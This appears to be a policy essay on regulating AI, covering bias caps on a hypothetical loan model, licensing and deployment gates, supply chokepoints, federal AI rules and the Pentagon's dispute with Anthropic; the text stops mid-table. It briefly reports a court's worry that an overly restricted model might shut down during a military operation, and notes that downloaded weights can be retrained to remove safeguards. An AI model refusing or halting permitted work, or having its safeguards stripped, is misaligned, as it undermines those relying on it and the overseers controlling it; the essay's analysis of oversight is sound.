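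The underlying law has changed less than its enforcement. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and only Congress can repeal it. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because liability will outlast the guidelines. Rejected applicants can still sue, and so can some states. But an applicant who sues must first find out that an algorithm rejected her and how it treated other people, and the New York law has mostly failed to produce that information.

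### Checkable rules, quotas and accuracy

The main argument for a cap is that everyone can tell whether a company has met it. Under Colorado's abandoned duty of reasonable care, the bank and a regulator could have argued for years about whether the bank's testing was adequate. Meta and the Justice Department had to agree on a formula and a list of percentages, after which the reviewer's job was largely arithmetic. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that audits and disclosures will not hold companies to account unless the law also sets standards and enforceable thresholds, and New York's experience supports them.

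The Justice Department objects that numerical comparisons push employers towards quotas. In announcing the June opinion, the department said that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. This pressure is plausible, since proving that a hiring test predicts performance is expensive and adjusting the numbers may be cheaper. But the objection is stronger against a strict cap than against the guideline the department wants to abolish, because the guidelines let an employer justify a low ratio and a strict cap does not.

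A cap can also make decisions less accurate. To raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.8, the bank could approve 90 more applicants from group B. If it chose them at random from those it had refused, 54 would default and 36 would repay. If each default costs the bank $5,000 and each repaid loan earns it $1,000, the extra approvals would cost it $234,000 a quarter.

The bank could achieve the same ratio more cheaply by refusing 263 more applicants from group A. About 237 of them would have repaid, so the bank would lose their business but avoid 26 defaults, at a net cost of about $105,000. Nobody in group B would be better off. A cap on the ratio alone thus rewards levelling down, which Imana and colleagues observed in some of their tests of Meta's system. A regulator could discourage levelling down by also requiring a reason unrelated to the cap for any fall in approvals in the better-treated group.

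Hartzog and colleagues argue that choosing a mathematical definition of fairness is a political decision, and that companies left to make it will choose definitions that suit them. Even a system that treats every group alike can be used to manipulate or dominate people, and a more accurate system may be more dangerous because it is more attractive to those who would abuse it. For example, a lender could use AI to find the highest interest rate that each desperate borrower will accept. If it overcharged groups A and B equally, it would satisfy any cap on the difference between them. Hartzog and colleagues want lawmakers to ask first whether such a system should exist, and to ban the most dangerous uses. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a bias limit as a complete test of fairness, but the limit can still be useful for a lending model that society has decided to allow.

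### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

A developer can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Much of the argument over quotas and accuracy is instead based on the assumption that the bank has one model and can only adjust its decisions. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that because developers have this choice of models, companies should have a duty to look for one with a smaller disparity.

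The idea comes from disparate-impact law, which traditionally has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice has unequal results, the company shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less disparity. Suppose the loan developer trains 200 models and finds one that approves 59% of group A and 49% of group B, a ratio of 0.83. It errs on 46 of 1,000 test cases, compared with 45 for the original. A difference of one case is far too small to show that the original is more accurate.

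Sometimes the change is as simple as removing an input. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its lending model. One allegation was that the model's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Imana and colleagues also found an alternative to Meta's system that splits an ad's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's method did and cost advertisers less.

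A search of this kind addresses part of the quota objection, since the same model evaluates every applicant and nobody gets a loan because of her group. But the developer still considers the effect on each group when it picks a model, and an opponent of disparate impact may object to that too. A developer that compares 200 models can also pick one that looked fair by luck, so the chosen model needs to be tested on cases not used in the comparison.

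If no alternative is both fairer and equally accurate, the developer and its critics have to decide how much accuracy to give up. The online lender Upstart let an outside law firm search for alternatives to its model, but by the firm's final report in 2024 the two still disagreed about when a less accurate model was good enough to adopt. A law that requires lenders to search for alternatives therefore needs to set the largest loss of accuracy they must accept in return for a smaller gap between groups.

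## The case for requiring permission before deployment

A regulator can enforce a bias limit by keeping a system off the market until its developer shows that it complies. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would do this for the riskiest software, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new drugs. One of his sample standards would make the four-fifths guideline a condition of sale rather than a reason to investigate. The developer of a hiring algorithm would have to show with 95% confidence that the algorithm does not under-represent any protected group by more than 20%.

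### The parts of a deployment gate

A deployment gate has five parts: a default ban on deployment, a criterion, evidence, someone who can refuse permission, and a power to withdraw it. For example, the bank may not switch on the loan model until a regulator has seen a test on 1,000 applications and is satisfied that the true error rate is below 5%. If drift later raises the error rate, the regulator can order the bank to switch the model off. The criterion tells the developer what to prove, and the power to withdraw is needed because otherwise a model that passed one test could stay in use however high its error rate rose.

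| Arrangement | What it covers | Who can refuse | Is it a gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | The company | A regulator | Yes, but only for the company |
| Product approval | One system, for stated uses | A regulator or a body it authorises | Yes |
| Self-certification | One system | Only the developer | No |
| Registration | An entry on an official list | Nobody, if the form is complete | No |
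| Notice | A planned release | Nobody | No |

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing, where officials review an application before deciding, from registration, which is closer to a formality. But American pesticide makers "register" their products with an agency that weighs costs and benefits before approving them, so pesticide registration is a gate despite its name.

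A notice rule can come close to a permission requirement. If the developer must notify a regulator sixty days before release, and the regulator can object, then the regulator has the power to refuse. But silence counts as consent under a notice rule, so an overworked regulator would let everything through, whereas it would hold everything up if developers needed its permission.

Self-certification lacks an independent decision-maker. The law can bar sales until the developer declares that its system meets the criterion, and can punish false declarations, but nobody else has to examine the evidence before release. Licensing developers leaves a different gap, because a licensed company can still release a bad model. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed dominant online platforms in this way. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licence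 that also required companies to register their models and test them before deployment.

### Three proposals and their common argument

Tutt would require approval only for the most opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms. The agency he proposes could attach conditions, such as limiting a driving system to highways, and penalise anyone who ignored them.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes making high-risk AI, as defined in the EU's draft AI Act, unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The provider would bear the burden of proof, so any doubt would count against release. Licences would cover particular uses. For example, machine learning can detect tremors in people's mouse movements that may be an early sign of Parkinson's disease. A clinic could get a licence to use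 this for diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not.

Eran Kahana, who also proposed compulsory warranties, would require both developers and users to hold permits. In Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles*, he suggests that a government agency should issue a user's permit only to those who can show they know how to operate the system. He also suggests considering a bond, a financial guarantee that the permit holder will meet its obligations. *The AI Resilience Act*, his rough draft of a law, would allow the authorities to suspend or revoke a developer's permit.

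All three proposals rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Some harms from AI are grave or hard to undo.
2. The threat of liability does too little to prevent them.
3. Evidence available before release can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.
4. A regulator can judge that evidence competently and fairly.
5. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of delay.

### Harms that nobody can undo

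In 1937 a Tennessee company mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting antifreeze, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The following year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Tutt argues that software that drives cars, assists surgeons or runs a power grid could also cause grave harm. The loan model is less dangerous, and the bank can often reverse a wrongful refusal if it finds out in time.

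Malgieri and Pasquale add that banning a system after release can do harm. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, some users were distressed at losing services they depended on.

Guha and colleagues warn that a gate may control the wrong thing. They found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers on creating a pandemic as chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise, and suggested that restricting laboratory materials might be more effective. That comparison is too old to be good evidence about current models, but a gate can prevent only the harm that a system adds to what people could do without it.

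### Liability as the alternative

Shavell's conditions imply that liability is a weak deterrent when few victims sue or the company cannot pay. Tutt adds difficulties specific to algorithms. It may be unclear whether a bad outcome was a mistake, since a trading program can lose money on a sensible bet. A biased result may come from the code, the data or chance. One company may write the code, another supply the training data and a third adapt the product, so a court may struggle to decide which is responsible.

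In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, written in 2023 before the EU had finalised its AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues argue for better liability rules instead of most advance controls. They object that the draft Act required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody can identify every error without already knowing the right answers, and data that are accurate today go out of date. (The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible".)

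Kretschmer and colleagues would instead assign liability according to the source of the problem and whether the system needs frequent updates. If a parking garage uses AI to read license plates, for example, the developer would be responsible for updating the system when the country changes its plate design, but the garage would bear the loss when a driver gets in with a fake plate. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the deployer would be jointly liable, because both can affect how easily people manipulate it, and they would have to correct unlawful results quickly. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may still want to ban some AI systems in advance, and that some may carry risks like those of nuclear technology.

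A duty to correct errors works only if somebody notices them. Customers of a parking garage will complain if the barrier stays shut, but a rejected loan applicant may never suspect that the model made a mistake. The EU has also withdrawn one of the two liability directives that Kretschmer and colleagues discuss, the one that would have made fault easier to prove.

Kahana's bond would help only when a company cannot pay. If wrongful refusals cost applicants $500,000 a quarter, a $2 million bond could cover a year's losses even if the developer went bankrupt. But if applicants recovered only one-fiftieth of those losses because so few of them filed claims, the bond would pay out $40,000.

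### What a test before release can show

The 1937 deaths were easy to prevent because the FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous. AI developers seldom have such a decisive test. Tutt argues for a deployment gate partly because it may be "almost impossible" to know in advance how a learning algorithm will fail, but this is also a reason to doubt how much a regulator can learn before release. His comparison with drugs partly answers this doubt. Scientists often cannot predict a drug's effects from its chemistry, but they can measure them in a trial. A regulator can likewise count the loan model's errors without understanding how it makes decisions.

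This approach is much less useful for rare failures. Another of Tutt's sample standards would require 95% confidence that a driverless car causes fewer than 80 injuries and 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the formula for clean trials, about 3.7 million miles without an injury would meet the first requirement. The second would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, which no company could realistically drive before its cars were in service.

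General-purpose models are as hard to license as to certify because, as Guha and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance everything people will do with them. The regulator must also decide which updates need a new application. If it reviews too few, its permission will cover models nobody has tested, but if it reviews too many, developers will have to wait to correct for drift.

Mistaken test results also do more harm under a gate. The earlier 1,000-case test would fail about six in ten models with a true error rate of 4%, even though they meet the 5% standard. If passing were compulsory, these models would stay off the market, at least until their developers could run a larger test.

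### Competence, capture and political abuse

The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, including 221 in 2023, so a regulator can handle many narrow products. But Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire enough experts to license AI more widely. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models when they wrote. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies and charging licence fees to fund the work.

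A regulator under pressure to work faster may lower its standards. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 2.8 years in 1986–92 to about ten months for standard applications in 2018, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warns that an FDA for AI could be vulnerable to capture and encourage "check-box certification". Tutt accepts that concentrating power in one agency increases the risk of capture, but thinks dividing that power among many agencies would more likely lead to inaction.

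Licensing may also protect established companies from competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could burden smaller developers most and leave the market to a few rich companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. He may have been worried about safety, but such a scheme could also have made it harder for OpenAI's smaller rivals to compete.

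A government can also refuse permission to people it dislikes. Malgieri and Pasquale compare AI licences to parade permits, which balance marchers' freedom of expression against public safety. But in 1963 officials in Birmingham, Alabama, refused civil rights marchers a permit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) that the city's law had given officials too much discretion. Malgieri and Pasquale's requirement that AI be "appropriate" would carry a similar risk. A numerical standard, such as a 5% error limit, would leave officials much less room for favouritism.

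Political change can also weaken a gate. Tutt's preferred model for his agency was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has since removed the effects test from its lending rules. A future government could likewise keep an AI regulator but lower the standard for approval.

### When delay costs more than it saves

Suppose one loan model in ten is bad, and a bad model does $500,000 of harm a quarter. If nobody notices for two years, the harm totals $4 million. A gate that catches 80% of bad models would prevent an average of $320,000 of harm per model reviewed. If a good model is worth $100,000 a month to the bank and its borrowers, each month of delay costs an average of $90,000 per model. Leaving aside testing costs and good models wrongly refused, the gate is worthwhile if reviews take less than about three and a half months. But if monitoring would expose a bad model within six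 months anyway, reviews would have to take less than one month.

These figures are invented, and there is little evidence on the real ones for AI. Researchers know more about medical devices, which the FDA divides into three classes. Makers of high-risk (Class III) devices must generally run clinical trials. Makers of Class II devices must usually show that a new device is similar to one already on the market. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, mainly have to register.

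In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of each new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than later ones, which added about 7% to the cost of bringing it to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. In an earlier summary of approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern reported that approval times for later devices fell by about 40% once the FDA had settled what applications should contain. Private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of later devices but only 7% of first devices, according to the trade publication Fierce Biotech. The delay may have deterred them, though small companies could have other reasons to avoid new markets.

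In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2015, revised 2018), Grennan and Town studied the American and European markets for stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. American regulators required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, while European certifiers checked only its safety. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in America about ten months later.

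But the American trials produced useful information. Grennan and Town compared European hospitals' use of stents that were undergoing American trials with their use of stents that were not. Use of the stents undergoing trials grew and became less erratic over time, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Use of the other stents showed no such pattern, and doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient.

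Grennan and Town estimated that longer trials would have increased the total benefit from stents in Europe by 5% to 8%, and that American requirements were already close to ideal. Their economic model does not count stents that companies never developed because of the cost of approval. The EU has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) notes that, until recently, the evidence that the resulting delays reduced innovation came largely from self-reports.

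**Relaxing the rules for established devices.** *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had moved later or not at all.

| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Patent filings | Up 200% | Up 40% |
| Companies new to medical devices | Tenfold increase | Up 200% |
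| Injuries and other adverse events | No significant change | Significant fall |

Rogers suggests that injuries fell after the move to Class I because manufacturers lost the protection from lawsuits that came with FDA approval. Safety improved most at large companies, which cannot easily use bankruptcy to avoid paying damages. When the FDA later deregulated some Class II devices that had never had this protection, safety did not noticeably change. These results support Kretschmer and colleagues' view that liability can sometimes replace control in advance.

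The FDA mostly chose devices with good safety records, so the results do not show that it could safely stop reviewing new kinds of device. Rogers estimates that moving every Class II device to Class I could be worth up to $132 billion a year. In a version of the paper from nine months earlier, which the Cato Institute summarised, the estimate was $55 billion, so neither estimate is a reliable guide to policy.

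### Applying the evidence to AI

Stern's results suggest that an AI regulator should publish its requirements before it demands applications. A developer that updates its loan model every month would miss seven updates during a delay like the one Stern found. Clear requirements would also help small developers, which cannot spend months finding out what the regulator wants.

Rogers's findings support strict review for new kinds of system and lighter rules once they have a good record. This approach is harder to apply to AI than to medical devices, because a loan model can change with a single update, while ventilator tubing stays much the same from year to year. An AI regulator would have to define which changes make a model count as new. It should also be wary of protecting approved systems from lawsuits. However, the threat of lawsuits would probably improve loan models less than medical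 devices, since applicants are less likely to notice a wrongful refusal than patients are to notice an injury.

The stent study supports collecting evidence after release. In the most optimistic case Grennan and Town considered, where follow-up was as informative as trials and cost nothing extra, the total benefit rose by 19%. AI systems could come closer to that ideal than stents did, because software can record every decision automatically. The bank would still need people to check whether those decisions were right.

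A regulator could therefore give permission in stages. It might first let the bank use the loan model on 1,000 live applications if loan officers re-examined every decision before it took effect. If the error rate were 8%, the officers would have about 80 decisions to correct, and no applicant would lose a loan because of the model. The regulator could then allow wider use with checks on a random sample. Staged permission would reduce the harm from delay for systems whose mistakes people can catch in time, but it would not be safe for a system that could cause a catastrophe during its first trial.

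## Chokepoints: where permission can be enforced

Staged permission works only if somebody can stop the bank from switching the loan model on early. A chokepoint is a place in the supply or use of AI where this is possible. It has to pass three tests:

1. Most deployments of the relevant kind go through it.
2. Avoiding it is expensive.
3. Whoever holds it can tell a system that meets the standard from one that does not.

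An electricity company, for example, could cut off almost any AI developer, and few could operate without power, but the company doesn't know which models make too many mistakes.

| Holder | Do most deployments go through it? | Is it expensive to avoid? | Can the holder judge the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Yes for the largest models, no for small ones | Yes, when training the largest models | They can measure computing use, but not error rates |
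| App stores | Only phone apps | Often not, because a website will do | Partly, by trying the app |
| Payment firms | Most paid consumer products, but not free or in-house ones | Yes, for those products | No |
| Insurers | Only where a law or customer demands cover | Not unless cover is compulsory | Sometimes, for narrow tasks |
| Large buyers | Only what they buy | Yes, for suppliers that depend on them | Yes, if they have staff to test it |
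| The deploying organisation | Everything it uses officially | Yes, for its own staff | Yes, on its own cases, with the same proviso |

Computing power is a plausible chokepoint for frontier models, because training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies make or rent out. It would not work for the loan model, which a developer could train on an ordinary office computer. Insurers are currently a weak chokepoint, since companies can usually deploy AI without insuring it, and some insurers exclude AI risks instead of assessing them.

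The deploying organisation does best on these tests. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute supports this choice, arguing that harm comes from how a model interacts with the people and institutions around it, so even a well-run evaluation of the model alone is not enough. But the essay warns against leaving deployers to manage risks by themselves. They lack independence, as a bank does when it expects to save money with the loan model, and much of the relevant expertise is elsewhere.

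An organization that controls a chokepoint but cannot judge a system can ask for a certificate from somebody who can. A payment firm, for example, can check that a lending system's certificate is valid without understanding lending. But in practice the certifier then has the power to refuse permission.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, it cannot recall the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass on copies. Users may never need a cloud company, an app store or a payment firm, so most of the chokepoints in the table no longer apply.

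How much it matters that some users ignore a rule depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 organisations download a model, and 99% of them obey a rule requiring approval before use. If the danger is wrongful loan refusals, the rule covers nearly all the harm, and a banking regulator can look for the rest. But the 100 organisations that ignore the rule are far too many if a single user could cause a catastrophe. A gate against that kind of harm would have to come before the weights are published and apply in every country where a developer could publish them.

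US federal rules show the same difference on a small scale. The government requires political neutrality terms in its contracts for language models, but agencies don't have to apply them to models they get under a free, open-source licence, presumably because there is no seller to hold to them. But the government's testing rules for high-impact AI apply to any such AI an agency uses, from any source. Having the weights makes testing easier because the agency can examine the model directly.

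### The US government as buyer and user

The US government is a very large buyer of software, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like credit and jobs. If a federal agency used the loan model to decide applications for government loans, OMB would presume that the use was high-impact.

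Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from the public. OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document all this or safely stop using the system.

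This is a deployment gate, but the agency holds it against itself. OMB does not set a maximum error rate, so each agency decides how many mistakes are acceptable. There are also three ways around the gate:

- **Reclassification.** An official can determine in writing that a use on OMB's list is not really high-impact.
- **Pilots.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still follow the required practices where practicable, and let people opt out when possible.
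- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew it every year.

The chief AI officer's job also includes promoting AI within the agency, which is an awkward combination with granting exemptions.

### What agencies did by the deadline

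Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can see some of the results. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 12% were high-impact, which is roughly 430 uses. Agencies had presumed another 110 to be high-impact and then decided they were not, about one for every four that kept the label.

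The rules led some agencies to act. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. But FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency had removed the high-impact label from some systems, which exempted those systems from the rules. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Waivers were rare, and the one FedScoop describes was for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

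Homeland Security published an update to its AI inventory in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department downgraded a border identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its record of the tool's safeguards. It also relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, although the reader had been operating since September 2025. The department retired a system that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, but it is unclear whether it did so because of the rules.

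The main way for agencies to avoid the high-impact classification is now to argue that an AI system's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, as long as an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who objects that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably greatly influence who gets the job.

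The exemption also assumes that officials have time to review the evidence properly. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture doubts his department can keep people in that role after losing staff. An outside check on which uses are labelled high-impact would help. The Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses, received such a check in September, when its inspector general called for better classification (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

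### Contract terms on "unbiased AI"

A second OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), uses contracts as the chokepoint. It carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI". Since December 2025, every new federal contract for a large language model must require the model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for bias test results, or ask what changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

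These terms carry a real penalty, which many AI rules lack, but they set no pass mark. A vendor can't tell in advance how many slanted answers would break the contract, or who decides that an answer is slanted. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies are still implementing it, and the Energy Department issued instructions to its contracting staff in May 2026 (DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026)).

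### Duke Health's gates

Duke University Health System in North Carolina has a more demanding process for algorithms that inform patient care, called ABCDS Oversight (for "algorithm-based clinical decision support"). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases with checkpoints along the way:

1. **Model development.** The team tests the algorithm on past patients' records, using measures that matter clinically, and validates it on data that played no part in building it.
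2. **Silent evaluation.** The algorithm runs on current patients, but the staff treating them do not see its output. The team checks whether it still performs as it did on old records.
3. **Effectiveness evaluation.** Some clinicians start using the algorithm, and the team measures whether it improves care.
4. **General deployment.** The algorithm goes into wider use, and Duke continues to monitor it.

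Silent evaluation is the most useful idea here for other industries. It would probably have exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model before any nurse relied on an alert. The bank could do the same by running the loan model alongside its officers for a month without showing them the results. This would affect no applicants and would give the bank about 3,300 decisions to compare, enough for a good chance of showing that a model with a 4% error rate meets the 5% standard. But a silent test cannot show how people will respond to the output, for instance whether tired clinicians will ignore the alerts, so Duke has a separate phase for effectiveness.

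Duke also requires an algorithm to pass two rounds of tests before clinicians try it in a pilot, whereas the federal government exempts pilots from the required tests.

Duke had 52 models in the process when it published its framework in 2022, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. That figure shows that the process can handle a large hospital's algorithms, but not how many Duke changed or stopped. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports outcomes for another large health system, whose process had led to ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. The hospital no longer needed the two retired tools, so the process had blocked only one tool. This could mean that the reviewers were lenient, or that teams fixed or abandoned weak tools before asking for approval.

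*AEGIS*, a rival framework, uses numerical thresholds and continuous checks for drift, while Duke uses a committee and periodic reviews. In a trial with a sepsis model, it could approve the model, approve it with conditions, refer it to clinicians or reject it. Fixed thresholds are faster to apply and harder to make exceptions to, but a committee may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure.

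Software connected to a hospital's medical records can't easily avoid the hospital's gate, but the gate does little to stop a doctor from typing a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on her phone. Small hospitals may also lack the staff to run four phases for every tool.

### One certificate for insurers, regulators and buyers

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes combining several chokepoints. Each deployment of a high-risk system would need a digital certificate that insurers, regulators and buyers could check automatically. The certificate would cover one system in one place for one purpose, so a bank could not rely on a certificate for personal loans to use the system for business loans.

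The system would get five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), externality (its effects on third parties), control (whether people can override it or shut it down) and auditability (whether its records are complete). Each score would have to reach a threshold set for that country and industry. If every threshold were 70, a loan model that scored 60 for control would fail even if its other four scores were 85 or higher. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to exceed the threshold. The certificate would expire after a set time, and the authority could revoke it earlier if the system drifted or caused a serious incident.

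Saparning predicts that insurers will be the main enforcers, since a company that could not insure an uncertified system would be reluctant to use it. The advantage of a chokepoint is that its holder could enforce the gate without knowing anything about AI, and a revoked certificate would stop working everywhere at once.

The scoring is the weak part of the proposal. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass, so the most dangerous systems would do best unless the scale is reversed. It is also unclear how anyone would score conformity with "professional norms" out of 100. The proposal relies on cryptographic fingerprints, which reveal whether anybody has altered a file since the review. Saparning argues that they would expose fake audits, but a test report that was false from the start would still have a valid fingerprint. The French company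 that hid its cheap silicone from inspectors could easily have submitted its records to this system. Saparning does not report a trial.

Once everyone required the certificate, all major deployments would pass through "a single scoring and authorisation layer". Saparning presents this as a competitive advantage for the layer's owner. The owner would accumulate data that rivals lacked, laws would refer to its thresholds, and it could charge more because nobody could do without it. One of his models is Boeing, which he says controls certification workflows with the US aviation regulator. Boeing is an unfortunate choice because the regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

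A single authority has some advantages. Developers would pay for one review instead of several, they could not shop around for a lenient certifier, and the authority would see incidents from every industry. But if it set the wrong threshold for loan models, the error would affect every bank, and no competing certifier could show that a better test was possible. A private owner would also have a reason to require certificates for harmless systems, because it would collect a fee for each one. The shared format for certificates could be valuable without the monopoly. Web browsers, for example, accept security certificates from many competing issuers.

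### When the gatekeeper wants something else

Anyone who can block a product for being unsafe can also threaten to block it for other reasons. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that handled payments for businesses the department considered prone to fraud. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts even where they operated legally.

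The clearest case in AI is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a risk to the national security supply chain. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

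Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Buyers can reasonably turn down a product that won't do what they want, but barring contractors from all business with the seller is harder to defend because it also blocks sales unrelated to the military.

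Contract terms can have a similar effect with less publicity. GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts points out that the draft would have let the government use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", whatever the vendor's own safety policies. GSA published a revised version in June, which was still a proposal in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

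Published criteria are the simplest safeguard, because a developer that meets a numerical standard can prove that a refusal was wrong. It could not prove this if the standard were freedom from "ideological dogmas".

**A right of appeal** helps only if appeals are quick and decided by someone who does not work for the gatekeeper. Anthropic waited about six months for the appeals court's decision and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Few start-ups could survive a similar wait and loss of business.

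**Competing approvers** prevent any one body from keeping a system off the market, but they can also let more bad systems through. Suppose each approver refuses 10% of good systems and approves 20% of bad ones. If a developer can apply to three approvers and needs only one to agree, hardly any good systems stay off the market, but about 49% of bad ones get through. If it needs two of the three to agree, only about 3% of good systems stay off the market and about 10% of bad ones get through, which is better than a single approver on both counts, though the developer has to pay for three reviews. These figures assume that the approvers make their mistakes independently. If all three used the same test cases, they would tend to miss the same faults.

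## Approval in practice: medical devices, driverless cars, the EU and China

Few approval systems that cover AI give developers a published numerical pass mark. The US FDA judges most medical software by comparing it with older products. California licenses driverless cars based on test miles and a written safety argument, while European and British authorities approve the vehicle or its driving system. The EU's AI Act will let most developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots, though much of what it tests is political.

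### Three routes to the American medical market

Developers of software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment generally need the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 such permissions for AI-enabled devices from 1995 to June 2026. The FDA granted 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

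| Route | Type of device | What the developer must show | Permissions for AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market, usually of moderate risk | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | New in kind, of low or moderate risk | That it is safe and effective for its stated use | 40 (2.5%) |
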